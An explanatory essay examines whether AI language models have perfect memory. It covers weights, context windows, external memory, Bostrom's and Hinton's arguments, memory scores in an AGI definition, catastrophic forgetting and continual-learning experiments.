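# Whether AI systems really have perfect memory

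## What memory means in an AI system

Memory in an AI system is information that the system keeps and can use later. The systems discussed here are mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which learn from very large amounts of text and then produce text of their own. Because these models are digital, people often assume they have perfect memory and permanently keep everything they have read. Boaz, in *Memento and Large Language Models*, instead compares them to a patient with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories but cannot form new ones. Some arguments about the dangers of AI rely on the claim of perfect memory, so it matters how much of that claim is true. The claim is hard to assess because "memory" can refer to several different things.

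Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in Large Language Models*, define memory broadly as a persistent state that is written during training or use and later has a systematic effect on the system's output. They complain that researchers confuse different kinds of memory and disagree about whether a document the system looks up is "external" or "contextual" memory. Their scheme has four types, the fourth being a record of events across sessions. But that record has to be stored somewhere, and three places are enough to describe where any piece of information is at a given moment: the model's weights, its context window, and files outside the model.

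### The three places

A language model reads and writes text in tokens. A token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark, and in English it averages about three quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability of each possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the computation again. A chatbot produces every answer this way.

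The computation uses the model's weights, or parameters, which are numbers, usually billions of them, that determine how input turns into output. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* gives -0.180, -0.080 and 0.191 as examples, and a human specialist who saw such numbers would struggle to work out what sort of model they came from. A training program sets the weights by giving the model a stretch of text, comparing its prediction of the next token with the token that actually follows, and shifting the weights slightly so that the right token becomes more probable. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. The program never files away a copy of a book inside the model. The book leaves only the effect of all those small shifts, in numbers that also have to serve every other book, and a given number of weights can hold only a limited amount of information. A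 model's parametric memory is whatever it can produce from its weights alone, without looking anything up.

The context window is the limited stretch of tokens that a model can take into account when it produces the next one. *Context windows*, a guide for programmers from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes it as a "working memory", distinct from the text the model trained on. The window has to hold the developer's instructions, each earlier message, any documents and images, the results of any tools the model has used, and the answer it is writing. Most of Anthropic's recent models have a window of one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 English words by OpenAI's rule of thumb. The window holds text word for word, but Zhang and colleagues caution that a model can't necessarily use everything in it.

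External memory is everything else, including files, notes and databases outside the model. Its contents affect an answer only once the scaffold copies them into the context window. The scaffold is the software around a model that runs its tools, keeps its notes and decides what enters the window. When it searches external memory and places what it finds in the window, engineers call this retrieval. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, keeps a file of notes from earlier sessions. Anthropic states that a new session starts with the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of that file, whichever limit comes first. Anything past the limit stays on disk and does not affect the session unless a later step opens the file.

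### Why a new session starts blank

Each reply in a chat is a separate computation, even though the chat looks like one continuous exchange. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes every request for text as "independent and stateless", which means that nothing from one request is available to the next unless someone supplies it again. Anthropic's service works the same way by default, and *Using the Messages API* explains that the programmer sends the full conversation history with each request. In the sample code there, the greeting "Hello, Claude" comes to 12 tokens of input. The follow-up question is sent with the greeting and the first reply, which brings the input to 30 tokens. Providers can reuse earlier processing of an unchanged opening, which makes the repetition cheaper, but the old messages still take up room in the context window.

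A programmer can write the earlier replies in that history by hand, and the model will continue from words it never produced, because by default it has no separate record to check them against. Anthropic is also testing an option in which its own servers store the conversation and the programmer sends only the new messages. The stored conversation expires five minutes after the last request. With this option, the model still needs the conversation in its context window to continue it.

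When a user opens a new chat, the history is empty. The model has its weights, which are the same for every user, plus whatever the scaffold puts in its context.

### One date, from the chat to a later session

Suppose that in May a user asks a chatbot about luggage and mentions that she flies to Singapore on 14 July. The date becomes a few tokens in the context window. If she asks two messages later how many weeks she has left, those tokens are still there, unchanged.

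In a long chat they may not stay in the context window. Some chat interfaces drop the oldest messages when the window fills. Others use compaction, which replaces earlier parts of the session with a summary, and a summary might well mention the trip but leave out the date. Even while the date is in the window, the model may miss it, because accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows, an effect Anthropic calls context rot. Many models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and on some older Claude models the service removes that reasoning from the history it passes to the model on later turns. If the model had worked out in its reasoning that her passport would expire before she got home, but hadn't mentioned it in the reply, it would no longer have that conclusion on later turns.

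Then she closes the chat. The full transcript may remain in her account, but a new session does not start with it, so the date has to be carried over some other way. ChatGPT's first memory feature, from April 2024, saved notes only during a conversation and relied on strong cues. OpenAI's *Dreaming* gives the example of an explicit request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. The feature could easily miss a date mentioned in passing. Since April 2025, a background process has also gone through users' past chats and compiled what seems useful, without requiring a request. But OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that the feature does not retain every detail of every conversation, and OpenAI advises people to use explicit saved memories for anything that must always be there.

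A note can also be wrong when it is written. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had a Claude model play the video game *Pokémon Red* with a folder for notes. The model recorded that a building was on the east side of a mountain when it was on the west side. Relying on this note, the model wrongly concluded that it had passed the mountain, fell from the same ledge three times, and finally walked back to the previous town. A full log of the session existed, but nothing had brought it into the model's context window, and the error came to light only when the researchers had the model compare its notes with the log.

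Even if the note about the flight is correct, the scaffold has to load it at the right time. ChatGPT searches a user's history only when earlier material is likely to improve the answer. A note that was true in May can also become outdated. OpenAI gives the example of a user at home in California who asks for takeout that is still open and gets a list of all-night places in Singapore, where it is 5:19 on Sunday morning. Its newer system rewrites such entries after the trip to record that the user went to Singapore in July 2026. This is sensible, but a rewrite in those words would drop the exact date, the fourteenth.

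ChatGPT stores saved memories separately from chats, so if the user deletes the conversation, a saved note of the date may remain.

### Why the date does not enter the weights

When a model produces an answer, it uses its weights to turn tokens into a set of probabilities, and no step in that computation changes the weights. Changing them takes a separate training run. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni, 2026) describes it as a basic shortcoming that existing models cannot effectively transfer what they pick up in context to their long-term parameters. Developers have practical reasons to keep the weights fixed during use. One set of weights serves many people, so a change made to record one user's flight would reach all of them. Further training can also damage what a model has already learned.

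OpenAI may use chats from personal accounts to improve its models if the user has left the relevant setting on, so the sentence about 14 July could indirectly reach a later model through its training text. That model would have different weights, and the sentence would be a tiny part of the text it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues point out that passages that recur often are the most likely to be memorized word for word, and one traveler's flight date is unlikely to recur.

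Researchers are trying to remove the barrier through continual learning, in which a model keeps acquiring lasting knowledge from experience after its main training has ended. Behrouz and colleagues propose a "sleep" phase. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, the model stops taking input, moves recent information into parameters set aside for it, and then trains on practice material that it generates itself. Google has published this research, but there is no sign yet of a product that uses it. Liu (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, reports a more direct method, in which a model with 27 billion weights edited some of them without any training run and became 6.6 percentage points more accurate on mathematics problems it had not seen. The result is preliminary. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI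 Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) found no independent replication and notes that every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. The edits also improved a skill, which is different from storing a specific fact, such as the day a particular person flies.

### Copying a file and recollecting a text

Liu's sessions could start from the original weights because weights are a file. Anyone who has the file can copy it bit for bit, keep it for decades and restore it after an accident, and the copy will be the same model. A chat transcript on a server can be preserved the same way. The popular belief about digital memory is correct here, and nobody can back up a brain like this.

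The weights file stores numbers exactly, but it contains no pages of text to look up. When someone asks a model for the opening paragraph of a novel, the model computes probabilities for the first token, then for the second given the first, and so on. If training left a strong enough pattern, the result matches the book word for word. If the pattern is weaker, the same procedure produces a paraphrase or a fluent paragraph that the novelist never wrote, often in the same assured tone. Chat software usually adds some randomness to the choice of each token, so the same question can get differently worded answers. A perfect copy of the weights inherits all of this. An atom-by-atom duplicate of a person would likewise have that person's memories, including the gaps and mistakes, so the accuracy of the copying is not evidence that the memories are accurate.

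### Five tests of a perfect memory

"Perfect memory", then, could mean at least five things, and the flight date can fail each of them separately.

| Test | Question | How the date could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | How much does the system keep? | The background process keeps other details from the chat and leaves out the flight. |
| Fidelity | How exactly does it keep them? | The user wrote "14 July"; the note has only "July". |
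| Access | Can the system bring something out when someone wants it? | The note is correct, but the scaffold does not load it. |
| Persistence | Does new experience last? | The chat ends, and nothing has written the date down. |
| Awareness of gaps | Can the system tell what it does not hold? | The model has no date and supplies a plausible one. |

Success on one test is weak evidence of success on the others. An archive of every chat a user has ever had would do very well on capacity and fidelity but be useless if no search found the right page. The context window keeps text exactly, but only for the session. The last test concerns honesty about the other four: a system that lacks the date can abstain by saying that it does not know, or hallucinate by presenting a false date as if it were known. Results also depend on whether the model is tested alone or in a scaffold. A model with only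 a question in its window must rely on its weights, while the same model in a scaffold with a good database may do far better on access and persistence. A claim about "AI memory" is hard to check unless it specifies which of the two it concerns.

Human memory would fail all five tests. The brain takes in experience continuously, but, as Qubit explains, only part of it becomes lasting knowledge, and much of the sorting happens during sleep and quiet rest, when the hippocampus replays recent events and probably builds them gradually into the neocortex. People also rebuild a remembered event from fragments and from their sense of how such things usually go, so a vivid and sincere memory can be wrong. Outperforming human memory is therefore much easier than having perfect memory, and a system can do it on one test while falling short on another. A language model can answer questions on more subjects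 than any person has ever studied, so its capacity is superhuman. But a friend who heard about the Singapore flight on Monday would probably still know of it on Tuesday without having written anything down, and the model on its own would not.

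## The case that digital minds remember perfectly

The idea that machines will remember far better than people predates today's chatbots. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out a careful version of it in *Superintelligence*, his 2014 book about machines that would greatly exceed human abilities in almost every field. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints his list of ten advantages that digital minds would have over biological ones. Two of them, storage capacity and memory sharing, are directly about memory.

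### More room and faster access

Bostrom begins with working memory, the information a mind can hold ready for use at one time. People can hold only four or five chunks, such as a familiar word or a date. He warns that it would be misleading to compare this directly with a computer's RAM, the fast memory that holds the data it is working on. One reason is that a computer can have billions of characters in RAM without considering them together. But he thinks better hardware will clearly make larger working memories possible, and he suggests that a mind with one might intuitively grasp some complex relationships that people have to work through by slow calculation.

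Human long-term memory is also limited, although people take in information so slowly that they may never fill it. Bostrom cites one estimate that an adult brain stores about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, roughly a hundredth of what a cheap smartphone held when he was writing. He concludes that the amount of information stored and the speed of access "could thus be vastly greater in a machine brain than in a biological brain."

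This claim is about capacity and one part of access, speed. The word "could" leaves open whether a particular machine would use that capacity, and Bostrom doesn't say that the machine would recall what it had stored without mistakes. He comes closest when he discusses reliability. He says that neurons are noisier than transistors, so a brain has to use several elements to encode a single bit, and that brains begin to decay permanently after a few decades. He concludes that reliable parts would make a machine more efficient and give it a longer working life, but he doesn't predict that it would recall things accurately.

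Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, had reached a similar view of working memory by considering parallel computing. Computers were gaining power mainly from processors running in parallel, and extra processors do not speed up every task. If a program can divide a fraction f of its work among n processors, Amdahl's law gives the speedup as 1/((1 − f) + f/n). With 90 percent of the work divisible and a thousand processors, the program runs only about ten times faster, because the remaining tenth must still run in sequence. The extra processors can, however, let a mind handle a larger problem in the same time. Sotala suggests that this would amount to "something like a greater working memory equivalent", letting the mind run more trains of thought at once and weigh more considerations when making a decision.

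A mind with this advantage could still be unable to repeat last year's conversations. A current model's context window is far larger than four or five chunks, but Bostrom's warning about RAM applies to it too.

### Sharing what one copy has learned

Memory sharing is the more striking of the two advantages Bostrom describes. Digital minds could acquire memories and skills by exchanging data files, whereas people need long training to pass on what they know, and a newborn remembers nothing its parents learned. Bostrom imagines a billion copies of one AI program that synchronize their databases periodically, so that every copy knows everything any copy learned during the previous hour.

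"Everything" here covers only what at least one copy has learned, which isn't the same as perfect memory. Suppose one copy hears that a traveler flies on 14 July and records only "July". After the next synchronization, a billion copies have only "July". Sharing protects a memory against the loss of any single copy, but it can't restore a detail that no copy recorded.

Bostrom adds that direct transfer requires standardized formats, because two machine minds that represent the same idea differently could not easily share it. He expects this problem among the first whole brain emulations, which are hypothetical computer simulations of particular human brains.

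Sotala makes a comparable claim about skills. A digital mind that had mastered a skill could package it as a self-contained module and give it to others. In the extreme case, a whole population could share a few modules and learn very little individually. This works only "to the extent that skills can be modularized", and Sotala counts it among the advantages that depend on minds being easy to understand and modify. Present language models don't fit that assumption well, because even specialists struggle to read anything from raw weights. A scaffold can still pass notes and programs from one copy of a model to another as ordinary files, which is closer to Bostrom's synchronized databases.

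Bostrom and Sotala were writing about machines that nobody had built. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, the abstract of a talk, Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a pioneer of neural networks, describes a kind of sharing that developers already use. He notes that digital computers use a lot of energy and require precise manufacturing, but they let engineers run exactly the same model on physically different machines. For this reason he calls the model immortal. An analog computer could learn with much less power by exploiting the quirks of its own components, but its knowledge would be lost when that hardware failed. A younger analog machine could take over that knowledge only by learning to mimic the older one's outputs, which would be slow.

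Identical digital models have a quicker way to share what they learn. Thousands of copies start with the same weights, and each processes different data. For each copy, the training software calculates how that copy's data would change every weight. It then averages the changes and applies the average to all the copies. Suppose a weight is −0.180 in two copies, and one copy's text would raise it by 0.004 while the other's would lower it by 0.002. The average change is an increase of 0.001, so both copies end up with −0.179. Each copy is now affected by text that only the other one processed. Hinton says this is why chatbots like GPT-4 and Gemini can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

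This sharing is the best support for the view from existing systems, because it explains how a single model can draw on more text than a person could read in many lifetimes. It gives much less support to exact recall. If two copies' changes to a weight average +0.001, nobody can tell from the average whether the changes were +0.004 and −0.002 or +0.001 and +0.001. A fact may still leave a recognizable pattern across billions of weights, so averaging does not prove that the model has lost it. But the copies share the text's effect on their weights, and Hinton does not claim that they could recite the text. The sharing also happens only during training, so a conversation with one copy of a chatbot does not spread to the others right away.

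### Altman's forecast

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, uses the boldest wording. *Seven Big Thoughts on OpenAI's Strategy & Future* (Kantrowitz, 2025) reports on a December 2025 interview in which he spoke of "infinite, perfect memory" for ChatGPT. Altman said that even the world's best personal assistant can't remember every word a person has ever said, or have read all of that person's emails and documents, but "AI is definitely gonna be able to do that." Kantrowitz imagines a chatbot that remembers earlier decisions a user consulted it about, considers how they turned out, and advises on the next one. Sequoia Capital's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’* summarizes another talk, in which Altman described a service that "remembers your entire life's context".

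Altman was making a forecast, and he rated current AI memory much lower. According to The Daily AI Show's *AI Memory Is Still in Its GPT 2 Era* (2025), he said in the same interview that AI memory is still in its "GPT-2 era". OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT, so the comparison puts memory several generations behind the rest of the product. Altman also has a commercial interest in the forecast because, as Kantrowitz points out, users would find it very hard to leave a chatbot that knew so much about them. That interest is a reason to discount his confidence a little, but also to expect OpenAI to put serious effort into the feature.

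The storage that Altman's forecast requires is already cheap. A person who speaks 16,000 words a day for eighty years says about 470 million words, which is under three gigabytes of plain text and would fit on an inexpensive memory stick. But those words would fill a context window of 750,000 words more than 600 times. Even if a chatbot had every word on file, its scaffold would have to select a small part of the archive for each answer.

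### Where "perfect recall" appears

In a chapter that discusses brain implants, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes a proposal that implants could let people exploit "the fortes of digital computing". It lists "perfect recall" as one of these strengths, along with fast and accurate arithmetic and rapid data transfer. This is a fair description of ordinary computers. A reader quotes the passage in the comments under *A visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong.

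Bostrom lists the advantages of digital minds a chapter later, and perfect recall is not among them. *SRG 4*, a summary written for an online reading group, mentions perfect recall only in connection with implants. *Superintelligence 5*, from the same series, describes the advantage for digital minds as "better memory should be feasible" and adds that they could share memories "at least for some forms of AI". Anyone who cites Bostrom for the view that AI will have flawless memory is applying a remark about computers in general to minds that run on them.

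### The argument in steps

The popular belief combines these claims into a single argument, which none of the four authors sets out in full:

1. Digital storage is exact. A computer can keep a file indefinitely and copy it without error.
2. AI systems are digital.
3. Digital storage is cheap, and engineers can keep adding more of it.
4. Therefore AI systems recall exactly whatever they have taken in, or will do so one day.

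The table shows which step each claim supports and which of the five tests of a perfect memory it concerns.

| Claim | Step | Test | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom: much more storage and faster access | 3 | Capacity, access | Future |
| Bostrom: a billion copies share what each has learned | 1 and 2 | Access, persistence | Future |
| Bostrom: perfect recall is a strength of digital computing | 1 | Fidelity | Existing computers in general |
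| Sotala: a greater working-memory equivalent | 3 | Capacity, in the sense of how much a mind considers at once | Future |
| Sotala: minds exchange skill modules | 1 and 2 | Access, persistence | Future |
| Hinton: identical models average their weight changes | 1 and 2 | Capacity, persistence | Existing |
| Altman: "infinite, perfect memory" | 4 | Capacity, fidelity, access | Future |

Only Altman asserts the conclusion, and his claim is about the future. None of the four addresses the fifth test, whether a system can tell what it does not know. Step 2 needs a defense, even though it may look obvious, because it would be false of Hinton's analog machines, which would also be learning systems.

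For existing AI systems, the first three steps are close to uncontroversial, but all three can be true while the conclusion is false. For example, a school that keeps only the average exam mark for each class can store that average exactly, back it up in ten cities and buy as many disks as it likes, but nobody will be able to look up one pupil's mark. The school discarded the individual marks before it stored anything, so better storage can't recover them.

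The argument from exact storage to exact recall must also assume that the system stores what it takes in unchanged, or in a form from which it can rebuild the original, and that it can find and use the right item when someone asks.

A model's weights may not preserve the original text, and only experiments can show how much of it, up to whole books, the model can reconstruct. An archive of transcripts does preserve the original, but a system may still fail to find or use what it needs. Bostrom makes a similar point about brain implants. He argues that feeding more data into a brain would do little for thinking or learning unless the neural machinery that interprets the data also improved. He was writing about people, but a chatbot with a lifetime of emails on file also needs a way to pick out the right one and understand why it matters.

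A defender of the view can reply that a future digital mind need not keep the memory it started with. Sotala argues that a mind with access to its own source code could improve its algorithms, design new mental modules and test the changes on thousands of copies of itself, if it understood its architecture well enough. If such a mind found that it forgot things, it or its human developers could add an exact archive and a better way to search it. The first three steps don't rule this out, and it makes the conclusion much more plausible for future systems than for present ones. But exact recall would then come from the mind's design, and a digital mind without that design could still forget.

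A designer might also decide against keeping everything, because a larger archive gives a search more chances to return something outdated or irrelevant. On The Daily AI Show, Altman's remark led to a discussion of selective forgetting and the technical and economic limits of perfect recall.

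## The case that current models are closer to amnesic

The view that current models are closer to amnesic is based on how they do in tests that psychologists designed for people, whereas the perfect-memory view draws on how well computers store files and on machines that nobody has built. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) used such tests to assess OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025), and concluded that current systems suffer from a kind of "amnesia" because they cannot continue to learn.

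Memory was only part of their project. The 33 authors, led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, wanted a testable definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define an AGI as an AI with mental abilities at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult.

### Adapting human tests

Hendrycks and colleagues based their list of abilities on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of test results. When many people take many different tests, their scores form clusters. For example, someone who is good at repeating a string of digits tends to be good at other tasks that involve holding items in mind. A statistical method called factor analysis finds these clusters, and the theory arranges them into broad abilities with narrower ones underneath. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten broad abilities,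 gave each one 10 points, and called the total an AGI score. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57.

In people, reasoning tests predict scores on other tests well. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that this may not hold for AI, so they give reasoning no more points than any other ability. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares ways of defining AGI, notes that starting from an existing theory prevents a model from passing by doing very well in a few favorable areas. But the theory does not determine how to adapt the tests to machines or how many points each should carry. The framework consists of task descriptions that people grade by hand, so two graders could give the same model different scores.

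### What the memory tests ask

Three of the ten abilities concern memory. Long-term memory storage is the ability to learn and keep new information from recent experience. To test it, the tester gives the model something to learn, then other experiences, usually 48 hours' or a week's worth. The tester then asks about the material in a new session, with tools such as internet search switched off.

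Four of the ten storage points are for associations. The model might be told about several invented people, each with a job and a hobby, and later be asked which one is the botanist. Or it might be taught a named cipher and asked to encrypt a message with it two days later. Three points are for remembering the gist of stories, films and past conversations, including which of two subjects the user raised first. The last three are for exact recall of material such as a phone number, a limerick or a short mathematical proof. Many well-educated adults would struggle to repeat a limerick word for word after two days, so a full score requires a better memory than most people have.

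The next ability is recalling what the model learned in training. Hendrycks and colleagues call this long-term memory retrieval, but engineers use "retrieval" for searching an outside database, so "recall" is clearer. Six points are for fluency, such as listing as many uses for a pencil as possible in a minute. The other four are for not making things up. One question asks about the 1961 inaugural address in which Winston Churchill said "ask not what your country can do for you". The speech was John F. Kennedy's, and a model passes by rejecting the premise. The model must also give false answers to fewer than 5 percent of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) puts GPT-5's rate above 30 percent.

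Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind and change it. A tester might give the model the list 10, 20, 30 and ask it to add 40 and reverse the order, or show it a whole film and ask about the plot.

| Ability | Part | Points available | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term storage | Associations | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term storage | Gist | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term storage | Exact recall | 3 | 0 | 0 |
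| Recall of earlier knowledge | Fluency | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Recall of earlier knowledge | Avoiding hallucination | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Working memory | Text | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Working memory | Sound | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Working memory | Images and video | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Working memory | Combinations of these | 2 | 0 | 1 |

GPT-5 therefore got 0 out of 10 for storage, 4 for recall and 4 for working memory. That is 8 of the 30 points for memory, compared with 49 of the 70 points for everything else.

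### What the scores mean

GPT-5's working-memory score is low because it lost points on tests with sound and images. It lost none on text, but the text tests use very short lists, so they are little evidence of how a model handles a context window of a million tokens.

The overall pattern resembles anterograde amnesia, the condition Boaz compared language models to. GPT-5 scored 9 out of 10 for general knowledge and got full marks for holding short text in memory, but scored zero for retaining new experiences. The comparison is imperfect because a patient with severe amnesia can forget a conversation within minutes, while a model can keep an entire book in its context window for a whole session.

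The score of 0 for storage follows almost directly from the rules of the test. In a new session without tools, the model has only its weights, which the earlier session did not change. The result was predictable, but it still shows that this design cannot keep new information from one session to the next, which people do all the time. It doesn't show how well a chatbot with saved notes would do. The rule on tools gives internet search as its example and does not mention the notes that ChatGPT keeps about its users, which could help it answer some of the questions.

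These results are also from 2025, and developers have released much stronger models since. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still listed scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and nobody appears to have published scores for a 2026 model on the same tests. The figures for recall and working memory may well be out of date, since Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to improve both. The 0 for storage is more likely to still hold, because any model whose weights stay fixed during use would get the same score under the same rules.

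### Why a model can't simply keep training

A developer could try to solve the problem by training the model further after every conversation, but training on new material can destroy what the model learned earlier. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and McCloskey and Cohen described it in 1989.

A toy model with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows how training on a new fact can erase an old one. The model multiplies its first input by *a* and its second by *b*, then adds the results. Both weights start at 1, so the inputs 1 and 1 correctly give 2. This is the old fact. The model then trains on a new fact, that the inputs 1 and 0 should give 3. Because the second input is 0, *b* has no effect on the answer and training leaves it at 1. Training raises *a* to 3, which makes the new answer correct, but the inputs 1 and 1 now give 3 + 1 = 4 instead of 2.

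The model had room for both facts, since it would answer both correctly with *a* = 3 and *b* = −1. Training on the two together would have found those values, but training on the new fact alone did not, because the calculation ignored errors on the old one. In a language model, many weights each help with many facts and skills. Its main training mixes text on many subjects, which keeps pulling the weights toward values that work for all of them. A later run on a narrow subject lacks that pull. Developers can mix old text back in, but this adds to the cost of every update.

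### An experiment on continual learning

*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) tests one way to limit the damage from finetuning, which is further training of a finished model. The model used in the test has memory layers, which contain a very large number of small groups of weights called slots. Any one token uses only a few slots. The method changes only the slots that matter most for the new text, so most old knowledge should be safe.

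The researchers trained the model on a stream of facts from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions. They then measured the damage with NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions, and compared three methods:

- When training could change all the weights, the NaturalQuestions score fell by 89 percent.
- With LoRA, a common method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones, the score fell by 71 percent.
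- With sparse memory finetuning, it fell by 11 percent, although the model learned the new facts as well as it did with full finetuning.

Hendrycks and colleagues had suggested that a long-term memory might be an added module, such as a LoRA adapter, that keeps adjusting to new experience. The 71 percent loss suggests that ordinary LoRA training would not be enough.

A follow-up, *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026), added memory layers to pretrained models and again found little forgetting. With full finetuning, the models learned less in those tests and became much worse at school mathematics problems. But the best balance between learning new material and retaining the old depended on the task.

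These results make continual learning look achievable, but an 11 percent loss is serious for a system meant to learn every day. If each new batch of facts caused the same proportional loss, about half of the original score would remain after six batches. Later batches might do less harm, but results from a single stream of trivia can't show whether they would.

Khoja, who co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, and Hiscott call continual learning the most uncertain of the remaining gaps. They think it needs a breakthrough about as large as OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024, but probably not a completely new approach. Khoja gives a 50 percent chance that a company will release a model with an AGI score above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030. This forecast is partly about memory, because such a model would need more than half of the storage points.

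### Whether a diary counts

Someone who believes in machine memory can object that the tests take away what a model uses to remember. It would be odd to say that a person who keeps a careful diary and always consults it has no record of last week. Similarly, a model with a searchable archive might count as remembering, even if its weights never change.

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers made this argument about people in 1998. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who keeps a notebook of whatever he needs to know. When he wants to go to a museum, he looks up the address in his notebook, whereas someone else would recall it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook is part of Otto's memory. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to AI and notes that an ability missing from a bare model may appear in the whole system once a scaffold adds logs and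 stored facts.

As *Memory in the Loop* (2026) summarizes Clark and Chalmers, a notebook counts as part of Otto's memory only if it is always with him, he can easily get the information in it, and he automatically trusts what he finds. Many AI memory features, including ChatGPT's selective search of past chats, would meet these conditions only in part. *Memory in the Loop* claims only that its own system meets them in one design, where the scaffold checks the stored record before every action and acts on what it finds.

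They also think speed matters. A lookup in a store inside the same program takes about 100 microseconds, so that store can count as part of the system's working memory. A lookup across a network takes about 110 milliseconds, so they treat that store as an outside tool. This distinction seems hard to defend as a general test of memory, since people often need longer than 110 milliseconds to recall a name.

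*The Library Theorem* (2026) goes further and calls a language model with an indexed file system "a different cognitive system". A similar condition applies, though, because the combined system is no better than the model alone if the model ignores the files and answers from its weights.

A model's test score can depend heavily on what the surrounding software, or scaffold, lets it keep. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, took ARC-AGI-3, a test in which the player has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard setup, which removed its reasoning after each move, and 99.9 percent in a setup that let the same model keep that reasoning. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* notes that rival developers have no access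 to the scaffold behind the higher score. The gain came from memory within a game, so it is not evidence that Astra would remember the game in a new session.

### Whether the workarounds hide a missing ability

Hendrycks and colleagues answer the diary argument by calling long context windows and retrieval "capability contortions", meaning that a system uses a strength to cover for something it can't do. A programmer can put a lot of code in the context window, and the model will work as if it knew the project. But this is expensive, it can overload the model's attention, and it does not scale to work that builds up over days or weeks.

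They think retrieval hides two problems: models cannot reliably recall facts from their training and, more seriously, have no memory that grows with private experience. They don't consider looking things up in a database a substitute for an integrated memory, and they think people who overlook the difference may misjudge how close AGI is.

How convincing this is depends on what the memory is for. An archive would do very well on some of the storage tests, such as returning a phone number exactly after any delay, which most people can't do. Other tests are harder to pass with notes. In one, a user tells the model always to use the Oxford comma, and a week later the tester checks whether the model still does so without a reminder. If the user asks for an email to a colleague, nothing in the request resembles the note about commas, so a search by topic might not find it. The scaffold could load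 every such rule into every session, but that becomes impractical with thousands of rules.

Skill is even harder to get from an archive. A claims adjuster who has handled a thousand claims is better at the next one, even if she can't say which earlier case taught her what. A model with all thousand files can look up a similar case and write down lessons for later use. But it begins the next claim with the same weights it had for the first, so any improvement depends on having the right files and lessons in its context window. This is the strongest reason to think that having an archive is different from being able to learn.

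The diary argument does make a good point about where the system ends. People count the hippocampus as part of the person, and a chatbot's developer may similarly build an archive, connect it to the model and sell the two as one product. Calling the archive "external" therefore does not settle whether it is part of the system's memory. It is fair to switch off a model's tools when comparing it with people who have to take the test without notes. But someone who wants to know whether a chatbot will remember her flight needs to test it with the archive switched on.

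### Where the two views part

Both sides can agree that computers copy files exactly and that a conversation leaves a model's weights unchanged. They disagree on four points:

1. **What the weights keep.** If most of the training text is recoverable from the weights, a model is something like a library, even if it can't add new books. If the weights hold mostly general patterns and a limited number of passages, a model is more like a person who has read widely.
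2. **Whether the model can recall it.** Information in the weights is of little use if an ordinary question does not bring it out, or if the model gives a false answer instead.
3. **How reliably the model reads its context window.** If it can use a million tokens as well as it uses a list of three numbers, a long window could replace long-term memory in many jobs. If it misses things, even text that is right in front of it is not safely remembered.
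4. **Whether external memory counts and works.** Whether it counts is partly a decision about what to call memory, and experiments can't settle that. Whether it works is a practical matter. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that the quality of the search matters more than the size of the archive. What goes into the archive matters as well: *MemoryTax* (2026) found that a stronger model could not recover details that a weaker one had left out when it wrote the notes.

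## How much of its training text a model keeps

Whether a model's weights are more like a library or more like the memory of a well-read person depends partly on how much they can hold compared with how much text went into training them. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) describes lawsuits in which authors call language models giant copy machines, while the companies that built them answer that the weights contain only statistical correlations. Each side is right about some books, because a model has room for only a very small part of its training text but can hold a few books almost word for word.

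### Measuring capacity with random strings

A correct answer does not prove that a model memorized it. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a training text that contains 2 to the power of 100 and its 31-digit value. A model that later produces the value may have stored it or may have learned to multiply. The same problem arises with ordinary prose, because a person can often guess how a sentence ends without having seen it before.

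Morris and colleagues trained small models on strings of 64 tokens, with each token picked at random from 2,048 possibilities. No string contains any clue about another, so if a model predicts one better than chance, it must have stored something about that string.

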